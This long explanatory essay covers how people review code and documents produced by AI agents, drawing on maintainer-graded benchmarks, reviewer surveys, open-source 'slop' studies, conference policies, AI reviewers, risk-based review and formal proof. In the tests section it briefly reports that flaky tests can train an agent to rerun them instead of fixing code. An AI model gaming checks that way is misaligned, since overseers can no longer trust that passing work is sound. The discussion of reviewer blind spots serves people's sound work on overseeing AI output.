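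The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, while human contributors can usually revise after a first review. METR therefore doesn't see the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines.

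METR used the maintainers' verdict as the standard, so the experiment can't measure how many faults the maintainers missed. They still found many faults in work that had passed the tests.

### How newer agents do by maintainers' standards

Later benchmarks include the maintainer's standard in the grading. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for its benchmark FrontierCode, based on projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task and set criteria for an acceptable solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading as hidden tests combined with a maintainer's checklist, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and project conventions.

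Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, meaning whether an agent meets requirements that it should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The theatre's shared addresses would be a fair test of the same ability.

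Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at the October launch, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and the others get a weighted score for the criteria they meet, so these percentages are not the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

Stricter standards also widen the gap between the models. On FrontierCode 1.1, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. On version 2.0, Opus 5.5 dropped nine points, while Kimi K3 dropped more than 26, to 17.7%. A reviewer who found two models about equally reliable on small changes could badly misjudge their reliability on larger ones.

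Snorkel AI reports a similar result from Senior SWE-bench, which requires both correctness and good taste. The best models it lists, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, met that standard on 34.7% of tasks. Agents have improved greatly since METR's study, but on demanding work they still often submit changes that a careful maintainer would send back.

### What reviewers ask for

Many reviewers say they apply a stricter standard to AI-written work. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes, and 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less.

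| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Most often approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Most often approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Check difficult logic by running or inspecting tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Check difficult logic by rewriting part of it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
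| Approve it anyway and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who is responsible for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents used tests more for AI-written changes but less often considered them enough for approval. This makes sense if a test may contain the same mistake as the code. Among the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, the most common reason (40.5%) was that the code might not fit the project's wider context. About 29% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong.

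Rahman and colleagues warn that reviewers could check the current change more carefully but give less attention to the structure of the project. Respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spent on each. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up the ranking, while design trade-offs and writing feedback moved down.

These answers are self-reported. The questions about human-written and AI-written changes also appeared on the same page, always in the same order, which may have led respondents to exaggerate the contrast. Public records suggest that the strict standard is far from universal, since most agent-written pull requests in the projects that Duma and colleagues studied showed no human review.

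Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,450 review comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests into 12 themes. The largest theme, with 38.5% of the comments, was what the code does and whether its logic is right. Simplifying or restructuring the code accounted for 14%, documentation for 11.4%, style for 10.3% and requests to undo something for 10%. Only about 5% of the comments concerned tests, and 2.9% concerned security.

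Security was the main theme in 5.6% of the rejected pull requests and 3.1% of the accepted ones. Documentation was the main theme in 6.4% of the rejected and 12.5% of the accepted, perhaps because reviewers turn to documentation only once they are satisfied with the code. Haider and Zimmermann did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model's labels matched a human's in 79% of a sample.

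It is also unclear how many of these comments people wrote. Haider and Zimmermann do not describe removing comments by AI reviewers. Duma and colleagues used the same collection of pull requests and found that AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' work in projects with both human and agent contributions. A count of comments also leaves out problems that reviewers did not notice.

### Experiments on what reviewers miss

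In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a person or an AI as the author. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect.

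This is a warning about large agent-written changes, although a long change isn't always a complex one. It also suggests that labeling work as AI-generated won't do much by itself to stop people approving mistakes.

Other experiments did find an effect of authorship. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, with two possible fixes for each. After participants chose, the researchers told them that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, though language models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted the bias. Participants also favoured fixes with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw, which could help a well-explained mistake pass review.

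An earlier laboratory study by Tang and colleagues measured how 28 people checked and repaired generated code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that participants could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. Telling them where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved performance on some measures, but it also increased their mental workload. Tang's participants had to repair short fragments, whereas Singh's only accepted or rejected a revision, which may explain why disclosure mattered in Tang's experiment but not in Singh's.

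*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) used planted bugs on a larger scale. The researchers inserted small errors, such as a changed operator or number, into AI-generated code given to students. The 917 students succeeded in 89.6% of 2,636 sessions. But this rate is for whole sessions, including those where the AI's own bugs were the problem, and doesn't show how many of the planted bugs a reader would find in review. Small local errors are also very different from a mistaken assumption about shared addresses, which looks consistent everywhere it appears.

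None of these results shows how often reviewers find faults in the long, multi-file changes that agents now submit. Testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that figure isn't a substitute because answering a permission prompt is very different from reviewing a pull request. Until someone measures the detection rate in realistic work, any estimate of how many faults reviewers miss rests on assumptions.

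### How many faults get through

Suppose a team receives N changes, a share f of them contain a fault, and reviewers detect a share d of the faulty ones. The number of faulty changes that get through is

E = N × f × (1 − d)

In an invented example, reviewers check 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty, and detect 60% of the faulty ones, so 8 get through. If agents then produce 400 changes with the same fault rate, 80 are faulty. If the reviewers, with less time for each change, detect only 40% of those, 48 get through, six times as many.

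| Changes | Fault rate | Detection rate | Faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 60% | 8 |
| 400 | 20% | 60% | 32 |
| 400 | 20% | 40% | 48 |
| 400 | 5% | 60% | 8 |
| 400 | 3.3% | 40% | 8 |

Of the 40 additional faults, 24 come from volume alone and 16 from weaker detection. If developers repair the faults that reviewers find and then merge everything, the share of merged changes with a fault rises only from 8% to 12%. A team could accept that share if each change is useful and its faults are easy to repair, but a bank or a hospital might care far more about the total number of faults.

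The formula treats all faults as equally serious and equally easy to find. Reviewers probably catch most wrong button labels but a much smaller share of mistaken assumptions about the data, so the faults they miss may be worse than average. Reviewers can also raise d by rejecting anything doubtful, but then they send back more sound work, and every resubmission adds to the queue.

The main reply to this calculation is that fault rates are falling. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported scores of 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.3% for the newer Fable 5 on the first version of FrontierCode in June. The best scores on the harder version 2.0 are already well above both. If the fault rate in the example fell from 20% to 5% and reviewers still found 60% of the faults, the team could merge four times as many changes without letting more faults through. If reviewers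 found only 40%, the fault rate would have to fall to 3.3% to allow the same increase.

Human-written work also has hidden faults. When Cognition audited solutions taken from real projects for FrontierCode 2.0, it often found subtle cases that the solutions handled badly, and an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability in one solution. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples and found more maintainability problems in human-written code and more high-risk security vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, though the models in that comparison are now old.

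CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, found an average of 10.83 issues per AI-generated pull request and 6.45 per human-written one, according to LeadDev. The sample had only 470 pull requests, and current models would probably do better. By these figures, a reviewer who trusts a change because a person wrote it will still miss many issues.

So the reply is right that agents can improve on human authors without being faultless, but it is less reassuring about review. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining faults will probably depend on facts that aren't in the code, such as how the theatre's customers share addresses. Reviewers will also go longer between faults, and Bainbridge's argument about monitoring suggests that this will make it harder for them to keep looking.

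## Generated work sent by strangers and colleagues: open source, academic papers and office documents

In the cases so far, the developer who ran the agent and the maintainer who reviewed its work belonged to the same project, so both lose if the review goes badly. But people also send generated work to strangers and colleagues who never asked for it. This saves the sender time but leaves the receiver to check whether the work is any good.

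Suppose the theatre's maintainer publishes the site's code as open source so that other theatres can use and improve it. A stranger who gets a change accepted gains something worth five hours of his time, perhaps a line on his CV. A change that takes him three hours to write by hand is worth sending only if its chance of acceptance is above 60%. With an agent the change takes ten minutes, so a chance above about 3% is enough. The maintainer spends an hour reviewing each change, and each one he accepts saves him four hours, so he gains only if he can accept more than one in four.

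In this invented example, the effort of writing by hand screened out changes that weren't worth reviewing. With an agent, any change with a 3% to 25% chance of acceptance benefits the sender but takes more of the maintainer's time than it can be expected to save. If strangers send 20 changes with a 10% chance each, they spend three hours and twenty minutes and gain ten hours of benefit, while the maintainer spends 20 hours to save eight. Each change also lengthens the queue for everyone else, and its sender bears almost none of that delay. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each keeps the gain from their own use while everyone shares the loss.

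### Reviewability

A good explanation can make a change much quicker to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) distinguish a pull request's correctness from its reviewability, which they define as how far it provides the context, evidence, limited scope and accountable human involvement that a reviewer needs. Suppose the password reset arrives with a note that its author assumed one account per email address and didn't test shared addresses. The code is wrong, but the maintainer can find the mistake in a minute, while he might need an afternoon to review a correct version with no explanation.

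The term "reviewability debt" refers to the work passed on to reviewers when a pull request looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or future owner is unclear. It causes extra checks, repeated questions and delays during the review itself, whereas technical debt makes later maintenance harder.

The evidence is a survey of 239 practitioners, apparently the same one that found stricter standards for AI-written work, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. About 58% reported a moderate or significant increase in pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The most common reason to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request was a vague or generic description (65%), followed by missing tests for changed behaviour and a very large change that the author hadn't split up (51% each).

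Even when automated tests passed, only 20% of respondents would probably accept an AI's restructuring that supposedly left the program's behaviour unchanged without further explanation, compared with 52% for a person's. The question about AI put more emphasis on explanation, which probably widened the gap. Reviewability debt is a useful term, but its size is unknown because Rahman and colleagues didn't measure reviewers' hours.

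### How large the flood is

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in the records of 294 popular projects. They projected the pattern of 2023 and 2024 into 2025 and compared the projection with what happened.

| Contributors | Pull requests per week, compared with projection | Share merged, relative to projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | +520 (+6.8%) | −1.1% |
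| Submitted more than once to the project | +497 (+6.9%) | −3.5% |
| Submitted only once | +25 (+5.8%) | −18.2% |

The 18.18% fall for one-time contributors is relative, meaning that projects merged about 41% of their pull requests instead of an expected 50%. That is a substantial drop, but these contributors added only 25 pull requests a week across 294 projects, or about one per project every 12 weeks. Returning contributors submitted about 95% of the increase.

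Afroz and colleagues couldn't observe who had used AI, and other changes in 2025 may have contributed. Maintainers who had become suspicious of strangers might also have rejected changes they would once have accepted. The overall merge rate fell by less than the rate in either group even though the mix of contributors hardly changed, which suggests that the separate projections don't fit together well. The number of issues, which include bug reports and feature requests, fell by 8% when the researchers had expected a rise.

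*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", a common word for low-quality AI output. It found 1,786, and the monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total. The real number must be higher, since many maintainers use other words or close such pull requests without a label. Part of the rise may reflect the word's growing popularity.

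The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 people, and the median author had sent one. A typical pull request changed 37 lines, and maintainers closed it within about six hours. Most senders took up very little of anyone's time, as one would expect if the problem is many people each using a little of a shared resource.

### What projects have done

The software project cURL, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, paid for reports of security flaws for six years. According to press coverage cited by Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated submissions raised the number of reports that reviewers had to read to find one real flaw from about six to between 20 and 30. The project ended the programme in January 2026. In terms of the earlier example, ending the payments lowers what a sender can gain, so fewer hopeless reports are worth sending. It also removes the reward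 for researchers who find real flaws.

Most projects with written rules on AI are more permissive than this case might suggest. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them, and 74% required human involvement. A larger study, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), covered 281 policies and found that 83% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code and 15% forbade it. The rules are very new, and of 92 separate policy files the researchers tracked, 84 were created in 2026.

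Many projects that accept AI-generated code don't want AI-written comments and discussion. Of the 281 policies, 28% forbade using AI to write these and 14% permitted it. This makes sense if maintainers use the discussion to find out whether the contributor understands the change.

The policies also listed 188 measures against slop. The most common were closing pull requests with little or no review (91), banning users (39) and forbidding fully autonomous agents (26). PocketBase, a database project, let only existing collaborators open pull requests, citing "recent LLM spam". Outsiders can still report a problem and link to their own version of the code. The browser project Ladybird also stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders, although *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that its policy doesn't establish that AI was the only cause.

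Individual reviewers describe themselves as more patient. Only 13% of those surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. Reviewers may overstate their patience, or projects may adopt rules for closing such pull requests only once they are overwhelmed.

### Academic papers

Conference reviewers are usually volunteers too. Earlier editions of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions each. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Both authors and reviewers may use AI, but the committee introduced three experimental rules for submissions.

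Each author may submit at most five papers. Prolific authors have to choose, so a submission is some evidence that they think the result is worth reading. The cap doesn't limit the number of authors, and submissions roughly doubled despite it.

Submissions are also public and carry the authors' names. A careless paper can damage its author's reputation even if the conference rejects it, whereas a confidential rejection does very little harm. The drawback is that reviewers know whose work they are judging, which can put unknown authors at a disadvantage. Anonymous review exists partly to prevent this.

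The third rule requires a video in which an author explains the work. The video gives reviewers some evidence that at least one author understands the paper, which good writing no longer does. But an author can read out a script that a model wrote. Live questions would be a better test, though they would take more of the reviewers' time.

The doubling doesn't show that the additional papers are bad. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026), the theorist Uriel Feige writes that works done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, are becoming more frequent. Reviewers can run out of time even if every submission is good. A computer can check the proofs in some papers, but people still have to decide whether the result deserves a place at the conference.

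Other venues set blunter limits. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows each author to submit up to 20 papers in 2027, but only one if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. An established author can therefore submit 20 mediocre papers, while a newcomer with two good ones has to hold one back. But the rule does stop people with no reputation to lose from submitting papers in bulk.

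SocArXiv, an online archive for social science papers, stopped taking new submissions on AI topics for about three months from November 2025, apart from some empirical research on AI in society. Its director, Cohen (2026), said the pause was meant to ease pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy. A topic limit is easy to apply, but it excludes good papers about AI and admits AI-written papers on other subjects.

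### Office documents

In offices the same problem has become known as workslop, meaning AI-made documents that look finished but leave the real work to the reader. An assistant might send the theatre's manager a polished 20-page report on the season's sales without saying how it counted tickets. The manager has to work that out before she can use any of the conclusions.

The best-known figures come from *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, and 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Respondents reported spending almost two hours on each incident. Using respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or over $9 million a year for a company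 with 10,000 staff.

These cost figures are weak. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and recall how long they had spent dealing with the result, and people remember the worst cases best. Offices also produced empty reports before AI, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. The estimate leaves out any time that senders saved, so it can't show whether companies lost productivity overall. BetterUp also sells services to employers who worry about how their staff work together.

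The survey is better evidence that people resent such documents. About half of respondents thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability afterwards. A colleague who sends one therefore risks a loss of reputation that a stranger on GitHub can mostly avoid. The recipient can often send the document back, but an employee has less choice when it comes from her manager.

Later evidence supports the concern about volume more than it supports the cost estimate. Anthropic's non-technical staff, for example, already get more output from their agents than they can easily read. If they pass some of it on unread, their colleagues have to check it. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to record the time that senders and recipients spend on the same tasks with and without AI.

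### What the defences cost newcomers

Rules that deter careless senders can also keep out beginners, whose first attempts are often rough. Open-source projects need some of those beginners to become maintainers later.

In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects under a mentor. They read the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and organisers. Mentors used to judge applicants by their proposals and starter tasks, but both are now weaker evidence of what a person can do. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked right, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply.

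Some mentors responded by watching applicants write code over a shared screen, and many reviewed submissions more suspiciously or spent time enforcing AI rules, which left less time for teaching. One organisation left the programme because it could no longer handle the work. AI also helped some mentors prepare introductory material, summarise progress and give contributors quick first feedback.

Xing and colleagues didn't interview any of the newcomers, and people with complaints are more likely to post on a mailing list. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme. The study also didn't measure whether newcomers learned less or left sooner, so it can't confirm mentors' fears of damage to the next generation of maintainers.

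Its most useful result is about how projects write their rules. If a rule depends on who wrote the code, mentors have to establish whether a contributor used AI, which one mentor called "next to impossible". If the rule instead requires contributors to understand their code, a mentor can ask them to explain it, which also teaches them something.

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which of 11 responses their projects were likely to adopt. The table shows six of these responses, with a judgement of the burden each would place on an honest newcomer.

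| Response | Likely to adopt | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated checks before review | 73% | Low if the error messages are clear |
| Closing changes with obvious warning signs unread | 71% | High, since beginners' work can show the same signs |
| Asking contributors to show that they understand the change | 67% | Some time, and they may learn from it |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% | Little effort, but closer scrutiny |
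| Asking for the intention or plan first | 62% | A wait for an answer |
| Requiring verified identity or a member's endorsement | 39% | High for anyone who knows nobody in the project |

The two most popular responses take maintainers little effort, but the second can easily affect the wrong people. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers gave no reason beyond "looks AI" for 117 flagged pull requests and cited the author's profile for 82. Some of these authors may have been beginners who wrote the code themselves. Only 4% of all flagged authors protested, but a beginner whose first contribution is closed within hours may leave without protesting.

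Disclosure works badly when it leads to closer review. One Summer of Code mentor ran extra tests after contributors disclosed AI use, and estimated that this added 20% to 30% to the review time. Careless senders can avoid this scrutiny by not disclosing, and only 14% of the authors in the slop data disclosed AI use at the start. Some Summer of Code organisations reduce this problem by letting applicants who broke the AI rules revise their proposals.

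Asking contributors to explain their work is fairer to newcomers than judging by reputation, which newcomers may not have yet. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 82% of respondents said that a professional response to first feedback strongly influenced whether they found a newcomer's AI-written change credible, while 23% said the same of an active GitHub profile.

It can also save time. Suppose the maintainer in the first example asks each of the 20 senders a question about their change, spending five minutes on each. The two whose changes are good answer well, and 16 of the other 18 never reply. He spends an hour and forty minutes on questions and four hours on reviews, and still gets the two good changes, which save him eight hours. If the other 18 all have an agent write a convincing answer, he spends 20 hours on reviews, plus the time he spent asking.

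## Replacing human reading with tests, AI reviewers and formal proofs

The theatre's maintainer can't read everything that agents and strangers send him, and he would miss some faults even if he did. Software can do part of the checking, and releasing changes carefully can limit the damage from any faults that are missed. These methods establish very different things, and each leaves something for a person to read.

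| Method | What it establishes | What a person still has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program behaves correctly in the cases tried | The cases and the expected results |
| AI review | Another model found no fault that it recognised | Serious or disputed findings |
| Human review by risk | A person accepted the changes that looked risky | Those changes, and the rules for sorting them |
| Easy reversal | The team can undo a fault once someone notices it | Reports of what has gone wrong |
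| Formal proof | A precise statement holds in every case | The statement, its definitions and its assumptions |

### Tests

Unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program, can all pass while the feature as a whole is broken. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends three other kinds of test for code that agents write.

An end-to-end test goes through a feature as a user would. For the password reset, it would request a link, open the email, set a new password and sign in with it. This would catch many faults, but at the theatre the test would still pass if the test customer had an email address that no one else used.

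A property test starts from a rule that should always hold, such as "a reset changes only the account of the customer who asked for it". A library then generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception. Osmani argues for these tests on the grounds that the inputs don't share the biases of the agent that wrote the code. But the inputs depend on how the test generates them. If each case has five customers with addresses drawn at random from a billion possibilities, two customers will share an address about once in 100 million cases. If the test draws from only ten addresses, at least two customers will share one in 70% of cases, and a fault triggered by shared addresses will show up almost immediately. Someone has to think of using the small pool or copying the pattern of addresses in the live customer table.

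A differential test runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and reports any difference. The other half of the developer's instruction was to leave login as it is. A differential test suits this because every recorded sign-in attempt should succeed or fail exactly as before. It can't check the reset page, because there is no older version to compare it with.

With good tests, the maintainer can read a page of cases and rules instead of the code, but he has to read that page if the agent wrote it. Tests also need upkeep. Osmani warns that tests which fail at random train an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code.

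### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it. In Anthropic's Code Review product, several agents examine a pull request against the rest of the code and look for logic errors, security flaws and mishandled edge cases. According to Anthropic's documentation, the findings neither approve nor block the change. At the product's launch in March, Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. This figure does not measure how often the comments are correct. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched another set of review agents in beta in November.

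Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is a substantial improvement, because all of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time. But the test started from known bugs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on sound changes.

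Public data look less favourable at first sight. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, April 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from open-source projects with AI-generated code. It compared outcomes by who had commented, using only pull requests on which no reviewer had formally approved the change or asked for a revision.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
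|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers only | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Where both had commented, projects merged between 61% and 68%.

This doesn't show that AI review makes a change less likely to succeed. None of the AI-only reviews included an approval, so in most cases a person presumably still had to decide whether to merge. Maintainers may have had little interest in changes that no person commented on. Part of the gap comes from pull requests that were still open. Among those already merged or closed, projects merged 56% of the AI-only group and 76% of the human-only group. The merge rate is also a poor measure of review quality, because a reviewer who finds more real faults may well lower it.

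Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that correlation is not causation, but they still conclude that AI reviewers should not replace people. They argue partly that the AI comments were mostly noise. In 60% of the 98 AI-only pull requests that projects closed without merging, at most 30% of the comments concerned a significant problem, as judged mainly by keywords. They didn't do the same count for human comments or for merged pull requests, where noise may be just as common. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier analysis they cite, in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI tools. Today's AI reviewers are probably better than those in either dataset.

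### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

A team can run several AI reviews of each change, but it gains much less if they all miss the same things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one review misses 40% of faults. If five reviews missed faults independently, all five would miss

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

or about 1% of faults. Now suppose that 30% of all faults are of a kind that this model never notices. Then five reviews, or fifty, still miss 30%. A single review by a different model, with the same overall miss rate but unrelated blind spots, would bring that down to 12%.

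In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the independent developer paddo (2026) raises this objection to Anthropic's process, in which Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. Anthropic has other agents vote on each finding, which removes false findings but can't recover a bug that no agent reported.

In paddo's projects, a model from another company reviews changes after Claude has reviewed them. In 45 of the 51 second reviews in the logs, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug made a program count a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

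These figures are rough, as paddo says. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious bug, and some of the bugs arrived in code added after Claude's review. The figures also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. paddo has separate evidence that models repeat their mistakes. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. That task tested writing code rather than reviewing it, but adding a second model takes so little effort that even this evidence justifies trying one.

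### Sending only risky changes to people

The Claude Code team at Anthropic published its full process in October, in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). The team considers whether a person has read a change to be an imprecise guide to what could go wrong with it, and asks instead which check is most likely to catch each kind of problem. A typical change goes through these steps:

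1. Before there is a pull request, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which starts without the first one's conversation, reviews the diff.
2. Automated checks test the change on several platforms. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. Unresolved findings block the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether no one, one person or two people must approve.
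5. The automated checks run again on the latest shared code with the change included.
6. Anthropic's staff use the new version first, and other users then receive it in stages.
7. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems, and switch the feature off or reverse the change if necessary.

Some files always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. According to paddo, these include the files for billing, the program that installs updates and the settings for the automated checks.

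The team wants most pull requests to merge with no more than one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks how often incidents happen and how often someone has to undo a merged change. If those rates rise, the team concludes that it has only moved people's time from review to repair.

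From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may have risen or fallen, since an exact doubling and an exact 40% drop would have meant 20% more reverts. Anthropic's models also improved over those months, and better code would have reduced the revert rate under any process. The revert rate also doesn't count faults that the team repairs with a new change, or weak design that causes no trouble until later.

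The team has also had problems with the AI reviewer. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns past incidents into test cases for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score improves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team says it still lacks a control, and that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. The people who approve a risky change therefore each know only part of the program.

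Elsewhere at Anthropic, people keep a larger role. A manager writes in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that legal questions and security-sensitive code should still go to human experts. The company also advises customers, in *ai in the pr review loop*, to be more cautious than its own team and require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. In July, members of the Claude Code team told Willison that they still reviewed critical changes by hand but increasingly relied on automated review.

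Review by risk works only if the risk is visible in advance. The theatre's password reset touches accounts and passwords, so any sensible rule would send it to a person. Months later, a change that lets customers edit their email address might look like a small addition to a form. A classifier could let it through without human review, even though it makes the old assumption about addresses a serious problem.

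### Undoing mistakes quickly

A team that can reverse a change within minutes can tolerate missing more faults. Staged release also limits how many people a fault affects. Both methods work well for common, obvious faults, such as a page that doesn't load.

Releasing a change to a few customers first works less well for catching rare faults. Suppose the theatre's customers reset 200 passwords a week, and a fault changes the wrong account 2% of the time, or four times a week. If the theatre first releases the page to 5% of its customers, it can expect only one wrong reset about every five weeks. By then it would probably have released the page to everyone. Restoring the old code also can't undo the harm if a stranger has already seen what was in someone's account.

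At least one team relies almost entirely on undoing bad changes. Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* describes a talk by Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI about a million-line project in which Codex writes and merges all the code, and people look at it after the merge, if at all. The article objects that calls to abolish review come from new projects, where no one is teaching anyone, and from companies that sell the replacement. The point about new projects seems right, because a program with few users and little history is much easier to repair than one that holds ten years of customers' records.

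### A proof of 17 million lines

Formal proof goes much further than the other methods because it covers every case. The strongest example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

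The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed that version too, using computer checks described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

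At ten seconds a line, one person working full time would need more than 20 years to read the original version and about five weeks to read the shorter one. Nobody had to read either to know that the hypothesis is true. People and models can use any tools they like to construct a Lean proof. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The proof's author, length and persuasiveness don't affect the result.

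The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove. For that, people have to read three things. One is the statement itself, which in ordinary notation is

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = ½

where s is a complex number and Re(s) is its real part.

They also have to read the definitions. For Re(s) > 1, the zeta function is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and a standard construction extends it to every other complex number except 1. If the Lean file defined ζ as some other function, the proof could be valid and have nothing to do with prime numbers. Most of the definitions for such a statement are in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which mathematicians have used and examined for years.

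A reader still has to check the assumptions, because anyone could "prove" the hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and this list also shows whether the author left any step unproved. The reader only has to confirm that the list contains nothing beyond the standard axioms. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, so it helps to check the same proof with independently written programs.

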